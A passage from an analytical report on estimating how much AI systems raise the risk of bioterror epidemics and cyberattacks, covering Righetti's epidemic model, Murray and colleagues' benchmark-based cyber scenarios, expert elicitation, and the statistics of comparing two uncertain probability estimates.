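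Righetti changes nothing in the model in response to the second test result, because he assumes that two opposing effects on O roughly cancel. Better plans should raise O. But without AI, the few graduates who succeed in the laboratory are probably unusually capable, so he gave them a higher O than he would give graduates in general. With AI, more people of ordinary ability would get that far, and they would be less likely to overcome the remaining obstacles unaided.

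Multiplying the values in the table shows how much each assumption contributes.

| Changes made so far | Yearly risk of an epidemic | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 1 |
| L for science graduates | 0.47% | 2.9 |
| L for the other two groups as well | 0.69% | 4.2 |
| R for graduates and others as well | 1.14% | 7.0 |

The trial result alone would nearly triple the risk. The rest of the sevenfold increase comes from Righetti's judgments about people the trial would not include and motives it could not measure. The last row, in which more people decide to try, accounts for nearly half of the added risk. His inferences are plausible, but someone who accepts the trial result and rejects the change in R should expect about a fourfold increase.

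In the baseline estimate, biologists account for about three quarters of the risk, because they are more capable and Righetti considers them more likely to attempt an attack. In the estimate with AI, they account for about a fifth, and science graduates account for 60%.

#### The simulated results

Righetti's published results differ slightly from these products because he used Monte Carlo simulation, drawing the uncertain inputs at random 100,000 times and multiplying them each time. The yearly risk rises from 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). The number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The risk rises less, by a factor of seven, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try.

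Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The first figure is lower than 0.15% of 2.5 million, which is 3,750, probably because the headline figures are medians of the simulated results, while 2.5 million is closer to an average. Righetti gives a range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths per epidemic. A lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that vary by large multiples, would have a median of 1 million over that range but a mean of about 2.7 million, because a few very deadly epidemics raise the mean. Both headline figures are therefore likely to be too low for a decision based on average harm.

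US authorities value a statistical life at about $8.75 million, so the 12,000 added deaths amount to roughly $100 billion a year. Righetti concludes that the scenario would meet the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which refers to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the 12,000 is an average over many years, nearly all without an attack. In this scenario, AI changes how likely an epidemic is, and any epidemic in his model would be severe under that definition with or without AI, because each one kills more than 10,000 people.

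In another scenario, AI or other tools also help identify more dangerous viruses. Righetti raises E to 30% and D to 10 million, which brings the yearly risk to 1.3% and expected deaths to 52,000.

#### What the shared inputs do

Both runs of the first scenario use the same E, so an error in E changes both probabilities by the same factor. If the true value is 10% instead of 20%, both probabilities are half as large. D also falls by half, but R is still 7.

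Errors in inputs that differ between groups don't fully cancel in the ratio. Suppose there are twice as many biologists as Righetti assumed. Biologists account for most of the baseline risk but only a fifth of the risk with AI, so p0 rises by 74% and p1 by only 21%. R falls from 7 to about 4.9, while D rises only from 0.97 to 1.09 percentage points. An error in an input that is held fixed across both estimates therefore leaves the ratio unchanged only if it changes p0 and p1 by the same proportion.

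#### The review

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti sought out experts with differing published views, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended superforecasters who had given high-quality answers in its survey. He paid the reviewers and advised them to spend about five hours on the task.

They read a draft of his reasoning, then gave a low and a high value for each parameter, for each group of people and each scenario. They used an online version of the model to see what their values implied before giving final estimates of the overall risk, which could differ from the model's. Afterwards they saw one another's results and reasons and could revise their answers.

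| Source | p0 (90% interval) | p1 (90% interval) | D (points) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–13%) | 0.90 | 7 |
| All eleven reviewers, median | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 0.5 | 6 |
| The six experts, median | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 0.4 | 3 |

Righetti describes the reviewers' medians as similar to his own, though somewhat lower for some results. That is a reasonable description of the risk levels with and without AI, given how wide the intervals are. The difference is larger for uplift, where the reviewers' medians imply less than half the added risk that Righetti's do, and a threefold increase instead of a sevenfold one.

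Their medians for expected deaths rise only from 5,000 to 7,000 a year, and so differ even more from his. An expert who thought AI would triple the number of epidemics without making them deadlier should expect deaths to triple too. Group medians need not follow that rule, even if every expert does. To find the experts' typical view of the uplift, an analyst would calculate each expert's uplift and then take the median.

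The review is also a weak test of Righetti's levels because the reviewers had seen his estimates before giving their own. He acknowledges accepting some anchoring in exchange for better-informed answers. Even so, some individual ranges for the same parameter did not overlap.

### Tying the parameters to benchmark scores

Righetti's scenario depends on the result of a hypothetical trial. Murray and colleagues wanted a model that analysts could update for each new AI system, so they used scores that developers can measure repeatedly. Their cyber study extends the approach of the Cybench pilot from one step of an attack to nine complete scenarios, which range from crimes by fairly unskilled individuals to operations by states. Four cybersecurity experts helped them choose the scenarios.

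Each scenario has four kinds of factor: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. To succeed, an attacker must get through a series of steps, so the probability of success is the product of the probabilities of getting through each step. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics.

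Small increases in several factors can multiply into a large increase in expected damage. Suppose 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by 20%, the expected damage rises to about $207 million. An analyst who looked only at the probability of success would see a rise from 2% to 2.4% and might conclude that little had changed.

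#### Data for the baseline, judgment for the uplift

The researchers estimated the baseline for each scenario from reports on cyber threats and historical cases. One expert in the relevant area then reviewed each model and suggested corrections. The baseline is therefore better supported than a forecast of an unprecedented epidemic, but with only one reviewer per model, the researchers can't tell how much experts would disagree about it.

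People who had not helped set the baseline then estimated how the factors would change. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. They estimated each factor for an AI system able to solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. The benchmarks were BountyBench and Cybench, the set of puzzles from the pilot. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues used language models as simulated experts, and one human expert checked all the resulting values for implausible ones.

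The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. A probability of 80% can rise by at most a quarter, and one of 2% by at most a factor of fifty, but the number of attempts has no such limit. The experts also disagreed more when the benchmark task was harder, so they disagreed most about the most capable systems.

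In the one scenario where the two were compared, the simulated experts' probabilities were close to the human experts'. Their estimates for quantities were often much lower, and so were the totals, by a margin that grew with task difficulty. They also expressed less uncertainty than the humans, especially about highly capable AI. If the same pattern holds in the other eight scenarios, a human panel would have estimated more uplift there and given wider ranges. Nobody knows the true uplift, so the comparison shows only how far the two kinds of expert differ.

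The researchers fitted a distribution to each expert's estimate of each factor and ran a Monte Carlo simulation for each expert. They then pooled the results, so disagreement between experts widens the final range.

#### Results

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than in the baseline. A second set of estimates assumed that AI could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks, and those totals were significantly higher still.

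In some scenarios AI raised the estimated risk mainly by increasing the number of attacks, and in others by making each attack more likely to succeed or more costly. It did not consistently favour skilled or unskilled attackers. Of the fourteen tactics in the catalogue, the modelled uplift was largest for gaining entry to a system, running malicious code on it, and causing the final damage, though estimates varied a lot within each tactic.

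Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They compare results within and between scenarios to show what such models could offer, and they hope that specific numbers will make it easier for critics to say what is wrong.

The October 2025 results are also more than a year old, and AI systems have improved greatly since then. In principle, an analyst can update the estimates by entering a new system's scores, without convening a new panel. But this assumes that the link between scores and harm stays the same, which is doubtful if developers begin to train for the benchmark or defenders also adopt AI. The method also gives any system that solves every task the same maximum estimate, even if one is much stronger than another. Analysts then need harder tests and new expert judgments to go with them.

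The baseline and the estimate with AI have less in common here than in the other two designs. Both follow the same list of factors, but the baseline comes mainly from data and the estimate with AI comes from human or simulated judgment. If the nine experts think cybercrime was more common than the researchers' data indicate, part of that disagreement can be counted as uplift. By contrast, a participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey who overestimates the general danger of epidemics will tend to do so in both answers.

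### Whole questions or separate parts

Both Righetti and Murray et al. divide a risk into parts, which takes a lot of work and many assumptions. An alternative is to ask experts about the total directly, as the survey did.

Murray and colleagues argue in their general methodology that separate estimates help people find the source of a disagreement and identify the steps where safeguards would do the most good. A model can also show where further testing would reduce uncertainty most. Specific predictions are also easier to correct. If a model implies that AI has increased damage tenfold but the yearly figures show no such rise, the researchers know they have to revise the model and can look for the factor responsible for the error.

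Dividing the risk also exposes estimates that can't be right. Righetti reports that forecasts of R in the survey implied between 1 and 100 attempts a year per million biologists. His other values give about 20,000 biologists capable of an attack. At 100 attempts per million, two of them would try every year, and with a 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic, there would be an epidemic about every two and a half years. No terrorist has caused such an epidemic, and the survey's median for all human-caused epidemics with over 100,000 deaths was 0.3% a year. Righetti suspected that some participants had misunderstood the question, and gave their answers less weight.

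The same example can also be used to argue against decomposition, because some parts of a risk are harder to think about than the whole. Experts who gave a believable figure for the total may have had no intuition for a rate per million people. In that case, a model built from their answers would have been worse than their overall judgment.

Multiplying the parts is also difficult because they may depend on one another. Suppose 1% of a group could succeed in the laboratory and 20% could overcome the obstacles outside it. If the two abilities are unrelated, 0.2% could do both. But if people who succeed in the laboratory are unusually capable, perhaps half of them could also overcome the other obstacles, which gives 0.5%. Several of Righetti's reviewers raised this point about an earlier draft, and it is why he set O above the rate he would expect for novices in general. An expert who estimates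 the total directly doesn't have to make this correction explicitly, but may well forget to make it at all.

AI can also change several parts at once. When Righetti raised only L for science graduates, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. Raising only their R, to one per million, kept expected deaths below 33,000 a year. Making both changes raised them above 100,000. A study that measured AI's effect on laboratory skill and held motives constant would miss most of that increase.

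Righetti's model covers one kind of attacker, and the nine cyber scenarios are a selection from a much larger number of possible combinations of attacker, target and method. So adding up the modeled scenarios doesn't give the total risk from an AI system. The survey question, however, covers every route to a human-caused epidemic, provided the participants thought of them.

The number of uncertain parts in a model also matters. Among Righetti's reviewers, low and high estimates differed by about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the risk of an epidemic and three for expected deaths. Direct estimates of the whole probability can be just as uncertain, as the factor of 200 between the quartiles in the later survey suggests, but their uncertainty can't be traced to any particular assumption.

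Righetti's review combined the two approaches by asking reviewers to estimate the parts first and then the total. Several reviewers gave totals that differed from what their own parameter values implied, but he found that the model was a good approximation overall. Anchoring may partly explain the agreement, since the reviewers had just seen the model's result. A better test would randomly assign experts to estimate either the total or the parts, using a harm common enough that the answer will soon be known, such as some kinds of cybercrime, rather than an epidemic expected once in several hundred years.

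## Why error in two estimates can exceed the gap between them

In all these designs, the analyst compares two uncertain numbers. The comparison can be much more or much less certain than either number, depending on how much their errors cancel.

### The variance of a difference

Suppose an expert's estimates are the true values plus errors, e0 for the baseline and e1 for the probability with the model. The error in the estimated D is then e1 − e0, and its square is

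e1² + e0² − 2 × e0 × e1.

Now average this over many experts whose errors are zero on average. The averages of e1² and e0² are the variances of the two estimates. The average of e0 × e1 is their covariance, which is positive when experts who guess too high on one question tend to guess too high on the other. With p0 and p1 standing for the estimates, this gives

Var(p1 − p0) = Var(p1) + Var(p0) − 2Cov(p0, p1).

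The covariance of the two errors is r × s0 × s1, where s0 and s1 are their standard deviations and r is their correlation. The correlation is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they move together exactly. If both errors have standard deviation s, the standard deviation of D is s × √(2(1 − r)).

If each estimate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard deviation of their difference, D, is 14.1 points when the errors are unrelated, 10 at a correlation of 0.5, 4.5 at 0.9 and 1.4 at 0.99. D is therefore more precise than either estimate only if the correlation is above 0.5. If one estimate is more uncertain than the other, some error remains in D even at perfect correlation. For example, if the standard deviations are 10 and 20 points, the standard deviation of D can't be below 10.

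### Errors that multiply

People who estimate small probabilities tend to be wrong by a factor, not by a fixed number of points. Someone who misjudges 0.3% by a factor of three says 0.1% or 0.9%. Those errors are −0.2 and +0.6 points, so they look lopsided on an ordinary scale, but on a logarithmic scale they are the same size. Logarithms also turn the ratio into a difference, ln R = ln p1 − ln p0, so the derivation above carries over:

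Var(ln R) = Var(ln p1) + Var(ln p0) − 2Cov(ln p0, ln p1).

From here on, error correlation means the correlation between errors on this logarithmic scale.

The formula describes only the uncertainty in R. An error that multiplies both answers by the same factor also multiplies D by that factor, so highly correlated errors have little effect on the ratio or the sign of D but can still make the size of D wrong.

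### How often one expert gets the sign wrong

Suppose the true probability of harm is 0.3% without the model and 0.4% with it, a gap of ln(4/3), or 0.29, on the logarithmic scale. Suppose also that each estimate has a log standard deviation of ln 3, or about 1.1, so about two thirds of experts come within a factor of three of the truth on either question. If the two errors are independent, the standard deviation of an expert's ln R is 1.1 × √2, or 1.55, which is more than five times the gap. If the errors are also normally distributed, 43% of experts would give a lower probability with the model than without it, close to the 50% expected by chance.

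The table repeats the calculation for other error correlations, and for a fivefold rise from 0.3% to 1.5%.

| Error correlation | Standard deviation of ln R | Wrong sign, 0.3% to 0.4% | Wrong sign, 0.3% to 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.55 | 43% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 40% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 28% | 0.05% |
| 0.99 | 0.16 | 3% | almost never |

Even with a correlation of 0.9, more than a quarter of experts get the sign of the small rise wrong. For 95% of them to get the sign right, the correlation would have to be about 0.987 for the small rise, but only 0.60 for the fivefold rise.

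An expert can get the sign of the gap right and still badly misjudge its size. When the true R is 5 and the errors are independent, 90% of experts' ratios fall between about 0.4 and 64. At a correlation of 0.9, the range is 2.2 to 11, which is narrow enough for an analyst to use. One expert's typical error is larger than the gap whenever the model multiplies the risk by less than 4.7 if the errors are independent, or by less than 1.6 if their correlation is 0.9.

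A log standard deviation of ln 3 (about 1.1) if anything understates the experts' error. Righetti's 90% interval for his own baseline corresponds to a log standard deviation of about 1.3. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the quartiles differ by a factor of 200, which would correspond to about 3.9 if the answers followed a lognormal distribution.

Real experts seldom report a p1 below p0, because few believe that AI makes attacks less likely. But in the cyber study by Murray and colleagues, one expert put a risk factor at a third of its baseline, apparently because they had ignored the baseline figure. A panel with no such answers isn't necessarily more accurate. Suppose a model has no effect and the errors correlate at 0.9. Half of the experts would then initially estimate a fall in risk. If those experts all raise p1 to equal p0 before answering, the average ln R is 0.2 instead of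 zero, and the panel reports a 22% increase in risk that is entirely noise.

### How many experts it takes

If one expert's ln R has a standard deviation of s, the average over n experts who err independently of one another has a standard deviation of s/√n. For a 95% interval around that average to exclude "no change", the average has to be at least 1.96 × s/√n from zero. Setting this equal to the true gap gives

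n = (1.96 × s / ln R)².

For the rise from 0.3% to 0.4%, this comes to 113 experts if the errors in p0 and p1 are independent, and 12 if they correlate at 0.9. But with a panel of that size, the expected result is exactly on the threshold, so the actual result would fall short about half the time. An 80% chance of reaching the threshold requires about twice as many experts.

| Error correlation | Small rise, 50% chance | Small rise, 80% chance | Fivefold rise, 50% chance | Fivefold rise, 80% chance |
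|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 113 | 229 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 115 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 23 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

(The table assumes that the analyst already knows how widely experts scatter. A small panel has to estimate this from its own answers and needs a few more people.)

None of the studies described so far had 113 participants. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts and recruited nine, each of whom had to make about fifty estimates for a single scenario. With nine people, the smallest rise that reaches the threshold is 2.8-fold if their errors are independent and 1.4-fold if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. With 46 people, the number of experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the figures are 1.6-fold and 1.15-fold. The number of experts needed grows with the square of the scatter in their opinions. If opinions were as spread out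 as in the survey by Parry and colleagues, detecting the small rise would take more than 1,400 experts with independent errors, or more than 140 at a correlation of 0.9.

An analyst who has each expert's pair of answers can calculate ln R for each expert and measure how much those values vary, without estimating the correlation separately. Any error that an expert made in both answers cancels out in that expert's ln R. This is impossible when a study publishes only a median and a range for each question, because readers can't tell which p0 belongs with which p1.

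### Errors that more experts do not remove

Those panel sizes allow only for noise. If the experts also share a bias of b0 in ln p0 and b1 in ln p1, the earlier formula for the expected squared error of an average becomes, for ln R,

(b1 − b0)² + s²/n.

The bias term is zero when the experts exaggerate both probabilities by the same factor. Otherwise, adding more experts doesn't remove it. Suppose p0 is 0.3% and p1 is 0.4%, and the panel is right about p0 on average but understates p1 by a quarter. Both estimates then average 0.3%, and expanding the panel to a thousand experts would only make it converge on the false conclusion that the model adds no risk.

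A large panel can also err in the other direction, by indicating an uplift where there is none. If the model has no effect, the experts' errors correlate at 0.9, and they share a tendency to overstate p1 by 10%, a panel of 1,000 would give a 95% interval for R of about 1.07 to 1.13. Because that interval excludes 1, a reader would take it as firm evidence of a small uplift.

The formula again assumes that experts err independently of one another, which is separate from the correlation between one expert's errors in p0 and p1. If different experts' errors in ln R have a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of the average can't fall below √0.1, or about 32%, of one expert's. When each expert's errors in p0 and p1 have a correlation of 0.9, that floor is 0.16. Since 1.96 × 0.16 is 0.30, which is more than the true gap of 0.29, we couldn't expect a significant result from a panel of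 any size.

Comparing separate groups can reveal a bias shared by the members of one group, as with the two discussion groups in the Cybench pilot, but it can't show which group has the bias. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that groups of human experts diverge on these subjects and that the problem of checking their estimates against known outcomes is still unsolved.

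### Why overlapping intervals do not settle the matter

Righetti's 90% interval for the yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.02% to 1.40% without AI and 0.15% to 12.75% with it. The intervals overlap from 0.15% to 1.40%, but the overlap doesn't support the conclusion that AI might well make no difference. Each interval expresses uncertainty about one level of risk, and the two together contain no information about whether the risk with AI (p1) is high when the risk without it (p0) is high.

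Requiring that 95% intervals not overlap is too strict a test of whether two estimates differ, even when their errors are independent. If the estimates have the same standard error, their intervals stop overlapping only when they are 3.92 standard errors apart, but the difference is already significant at 2.77. With an error correlation of 0.9, it is significant at 0.88, where the intervals mostly overlap. As far as noise goes, intervals that don't overlap are enough to show a difference. The difference is then significant whatever the correlation, because the standard deviation of a difference can't exceed the sum of the two standard deviations.

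We can estimate how much the correlation matters in Righetti's case by treating both intervals as lognormal and keeping his ratio of 7. This is an approximation, because his simulated distribution with AI is somewhat lopsided. The log standard deviations are then 1.29 without AI and 1.35 with it.

| Error correlation | 90% range for R | Chance that R is below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 to 150 | 15% |
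| 0.5 | 0.8 to 62 | 7% |
| 0.9 | 2.6 to 19 | 0.05% |
| 0.95 | 3.5 to 14 | about 2 in a million |

All four rows are compatible with the same pair of published intervals. In the first row, Righetti would hardly know whether AI raises the risk, and in the last he would know the ratio to within a factor of two. Readers would have to examine his model to learn how uncertain his uplift estimate is.

### Drawing shared inputs once

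Both runs of Righetti's model include the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, which he puts at 20% with a range of 10% to 40%. In each trial of a Monte Carlo simulation, an analyst can draw this number once and use it for both p0 and p1, or draw it separately for each. The choice changes the interval for the difference between p0 and p1, but not the interval for either probability.

With his central values for everything else, the results for a few draws are as follows.

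| Chance used for p0 | Chance used for p1 | p0 | p1 | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.08% | 0.57% | 7 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.32% | 2.27% | 7 |
| 10% | 40% | 0.08% | 2.27% | 28 |
| 40% | 10% | 0.32% | 0.57% | 1.8 |

The last two rows describe impossible comparisons. Righetti assumes in this scenario that AI doesn't affect what happens after a release, so the true chance is the same with and without AI, whatever its value. Drawing it separately for each case overstates the uncertainty about the uplift.

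But sharing this input alone doesn't make the ratio precise. On the logarithmic scale, a range of 10% to 40% accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in p0 or p1. If the simulation shared it and drew everything else separately, the error correlation would be about 0.1, and the 90% range for R would still be roughly 0.4 to 130. Righetti attributes the width of his baseline results mainly to the severity of epidemics, which affects deaths but not p0 or p1, and to the share of biologists who would attempt an attack. To reach a correlation of 0.9 or more, the two runs therefore have to share the uncertainty about people's motives as well.

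That is less straightforward, because he assumes that AI changes the motives of science graduates and of the least educated group. A good solution is to draw the baseline rate once for both runs and multiply it by a separate factor for the effect of AI. The factor's range reflects the analyst's uncertainty about that effect, while uncertainty about how many people would attempt an attack without AI applies equally to both runs. The same method works for the share of people who can succeed in the laboratory.

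Righetti subtracts the baseline from each AI scenario and estimates the added risk at about 1 percentage point, with a range of 0.1 to 10. Subtracting the ends of his two intervals gives a similar range, 0.13 to 11.35. This method is correct only if p0 and p1 always rise and fall together. If they were drawn independently, p1 would be below p0 about 15% of the time, and the 90% range for D would begin below zero.

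When several experts estimate the inputs, Murray and colleagues simulate one expert at a time. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles each of the four factors in a cybercrime model and another thinks it changes none of them. Under this method, damage either rises sixteenfold or stays the same, and the average is an 8.5-fold increase. If the simulation instead picked an expert at random for each factor, the average would fall to 5.1-fold. Only one in eight results would match what either expert believes, and the rest would lie in between, which would hide the experts' disagreement.

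### Treating the baseline as exact

Murray and colleagues keep each expert's estimates for the situation with AI together, but the experts did not supply the baseline. In their charts of uplift, each bar's height is the average damage with AI divided by the average baseline damage. The error bars show the middle half of the results with AI, divided by the same average baseline. According to the captions, they express uncertainty in the estimate with AI. They leave out uncertainty about the baseline.

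Ignoring the error in the baseline, p0, can make the error bars on the ratio p1/p0 too short or too long. If p0 and p1 each have a log standard deviation of ln 3, treating p0 as fixed gives a middle half that extends by a factor of 2.1 in either direction. Including an independent error in p0 widens this to 2.9, but if the two errors have a correlation of 0.9, the correct factor is only 1.4. When both estimates are equally uncertain, the error bars are too short for correlations below 0.5 and too long for correlations above it.

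It isn't obvious which applies here. The baseline is uncertain because, as Murray and colleagues explain, attackers publish little about their operations, victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and sources give widely different values for the same statistic. If the experts with AI in mind formed their own view of the level of crime, errors in the data would be unrelated to theirs and the bars would be too short. If they took the baseline as given and scaled it up, any error in it would pass into their answers and largely cancel in the ratio. The expert who answered with a third of the baseline evidently did not scale it up, but most of the panel may have.

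### The gap between medians

The medians for two questions can come from different experts, so subtracting one median from the other may give a result unlike the typical expert's view. Suppose three experts give these yearly probabilities.

| Expert | p0 | p1 | D (points) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 3% | 2.7 | 10 |
| 3 | 1% | 1.1% | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.1 | 2 |

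The median answers to the two questions are 0.3% and 1.1%, a gap of 0.8 points and a ratio of 3.7. No expert's own two estimates have that gap or that ratio. The median gap between an expert's two estimates is 0.1 points, and the median ratio is 2.

Even the direction of the estimated change can be wrong. If the three experts' probabilities without and with the model were 1% and 4%, 3% and 2.5%, and 2% and 1.9%, two of the three would expect the risk to fall, but the median would rise from 2% to 2.5%.

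Averages don't have this problem, because the average p1 minus the average p0 always equals the average D, which is 0.97 points in the table. For ratios, the geometric mean (the exponential of the average logarithm) works the same way. The geometric means of p0 and p1 in the table are 0.31% and 0.87%, and their ratio, 2.8, equals the geometric mean of the three experts' ratios. But a single extreme answer affects an average far more than a median. The best summary for readers is the list of paired answers.

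Averages of skewed distributions can also mislead when the two estimates have ranges of different shapes. In two of the nine cyber scenarios, the estimated damage was lower with the AI systems of October 2025 than without any. The language models that Murray and colleagues used as simulated experts argued that current tools would cause some attackers more trouble than they were worth. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which alone lowers the average. For a lognormal quantity, reducing the log standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 lowers the mean by 31% and leaves the median unchanged. The same change in all four factors of a model would lower the average damage by 78% without changing any of their medians.

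### Are difference scores unreliable?

Educational psychologists faced a similar problem when they subtracted pupils' scores on one test from their scores on a later one, and many of them concluded that such differences are not worth calculating. Their argument concerns reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people and not the accidents of one sitting. If two tests have the same spread and the same reliability, and the accidents of the two sittings are unrelated, then

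reliability of the difference = (reliability of each test − correlation between tests) / (1 − correlation between tests).

If two tests each have a respectable reliability of 0.8 and their scores correlate at 0.7, the difference between the scores has a reliability of only 0.33. *Critique of Difference Scores*, a set of course notes, explains the criticism with an extreme case in which nobody's true score changes, so the observed differences are all noise and their reliability is zero.

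Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, argued that gain scores are rarely useful, however much one refines them, mainly because a gain depends systematically on the error in the earlier score. A pupil who has a bad day at the first test will appear to improve. Likewise, an expert whose p0 happens to be too low will appear to expect a large uplift. If answers to the two questions were unrelated and equally spread, the correlation between ln p0 and ln R would be −0.71 from arithmetic alone. An analyst who found such a correlation might wrongly conclude that people who consider the present safe are more worried about AI.

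Other researchers thought this verdict too harsh. David Rogosa and John Willett used algebra and a worked example to dispute the "myth" that difference scores are always unreliable, in a 1983 article included in the Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change*. Williams and Zimmerman showed in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?* (1996) that the usual formula assumes the least favourable case, in which both sets of scores have the same spread. If an intervention affects some people much more than others, the later scores spread out and the differences become more reliable. For example, if the later scores are ten times as spread out as the earlier ones, the earlier and later tests have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, and the true scores have a correlation of 0.5, then the difference has a reliability of 0.89. Something similar may happen with expert panels,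 since the cyber experts disagreed more about quantities such as the number of attackers as the AI system became more capable.

For estimates of uplift, the more important reply is that reliability measures how well the gaps distinguish one person from another, whereas a risk analyst usually wants the average gap. For example, 25 experts might give answers with a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale and a reliability of 0.8.

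| Correlation between ln p0 and ln p1 | Reliability of the gap | Experts correctly placed above or below the average gap | Standard error of the average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 85% | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 78% | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 70% | 0.15 |
| 0.79 | 0.05 | 57% | 0.13 |

As the correlation between experts' two estimates rises, the average gap becomes more precise, but it becomes harder to tell which experts expect more uplift than their colleagues. This happens when experts disagree about the general level of danger but agree about what AI adds, because their individual gaps are then nearly identical. Gaps that vary so little give a precise average but are hard to rank. Cronbach and Furby accepted the use of the average, writing that the difference between the two sample means is the best available estimate of the average true change.

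"Error" has a narrower meaning in psychometrics than in the rest of this discussion. A forecaster who always triples the risk makes a large error, but psychometricians treat that pessimism as part of the person's true score and count only departures from that score as error. This distinction explains why, in Williams and Zimmerman's results, a higher correlation between people's lasting views makes the gap less reliable, while a correlation between momentary errors makes it more reliable. In the third row of the table, a correlation of 0.5 between the momentary errors in an expert's two answers would raise the reliability from 0.33 to 0.50. Cronbach and Furby had already observed that two scores from one sitting or one observer usually correlate more than independent scores do.

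Overall and Woodward called the consequence for experiments a paradox in *Unreliability of difference scores* (1975). In *Reassertion of the paradoxical power of tests of significance* (1976), they argued that tests of a treatment's effect are most powerful when the reliability of the differences is zero. This holds if reliability is low because everyone responds to the treatment in the same way. Poor measurements also lower reliability, but they reduce the test's power. *Reliability of measurement and power of significance tests based on differences* (1993) explains that reliability depends on the relative sizes of true variation and error, while power depends on their absolute sizes. Humphreys and Drasgow, in *Some comments on the relation between reliability and statistical power* (1989), objected to the view that reliability is unimportant, partly because the statistical model behind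 it rarely suits psychological data. An analyst therefore shouldn't take low reliability as a good sign without finding out its cause.

The criticism does apply when someone uses the gaps to judge individual experts, for example to pick the panel's most worried members for an interview or to give extreme answers less weight. Frederic Lord calculated how often a difference between two scores leads to a correct judgment about a student, and found that the difference can be quite useful even when its reliability is very low. But he also proposed estimating a person's true change from both scores instead of subtracting one from the other. When the two sets of answers are equally spread and equally reliable, his method moves each gap towards the group's average. At a reliability of 0.33, an expert whose ln R is 0.9 above the panel's average probably has a settled view only about 0.3 above it.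 On the ratio scale, this expert seems to expect 2.5 times as much uplift as the panel, but if asked again would probably give a figure nearer 1.35 times.

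## Differences between the estimates that AI did not cause

The way an analyst collects p0 and p1 can also create a gap between them. If p0 comes from crime statistics and p1 from a panel, or if the same people approach the two questions differently, part of the gap would exist even if the AI model had no effect. This bias can create an apparent uplift, hide a real one or reverse its sign.

### Two scenarios in which AI seemed to reduce the damage

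In two of the nine scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, the estimate with the AI systems of October 2025 was lower than the baseline. In one, the cyber unit of a leading state steals designs from a large aerospace and weapons contractor. In the other, a criminal group of about ten people extorts ransoms from large companies. A single language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated all five experts who supplied the estimates for the case with AI.

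In the espionage scenario, all four factors fell: the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage they did. In the ransom scenario, AI raised the chance of success and didn't reduce the number of attacks, so the fall in estimated harm must have come from less damage per successful attack.

Murray and colleagues believe the cause was a combination of the friction that the simulated experts expected from AI tools and the narrower ranges they gave. Even slight friction compounds, since a 10% fall in each of four factors lowers the total by 34%. But the simulated experts conceded that a top state unit could limit the friction, and attackers can stop using a tool that hinders them.

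The simulated experts were given the baseline ranges but often didn't reproduce their width or long tails, so the narrower ranges are not an effect of AI. The same two causes lowered individual factors in three more scenarios, where other factors rose enough to hide the effect. The estimated uplift in those three is therefore probably too low as well.

### How the average can fall while the best guess rises

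For quantities such as the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose mean is

mean = (low + 4 × mode + high) / 6.

The mode is the most likely value, and low and high are the smallest and largest values the distribution allows. The researchers choose these limits to fit the range the expert gave. The table shows the formula applied to invented estimates.

| Estimate | Low | Mode | High | Mean |
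|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 10 | 100 | 23.5 |
| With AI | 8 | 12 | 18 | 12.3 |
| With AI, keeping the baseline's proportions | 1.2 | 12 | 120 | 28.2 |

Between the first two rows, the most likely value rises by a fifth, but the mean nearly halves. The high end of the baseline's range contributes 16.7 of its mean of 23.5. The second row allows nothing above 18, so its mean would be below the baseline's whatever its most likely value. The third row keeps the second row's most likely value but uses a range shaped like the baseline's. The resulting mean implies an uplift of 1.2, whereas the mismatched ranges imply 0.52.

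Using medians instead of means would help little here, because the medians of the first two distributions are about 20 and 12. The ratio of the modes recovers the 1.2, but modes can't replace means in the risk model because expected damage depends on the tails.

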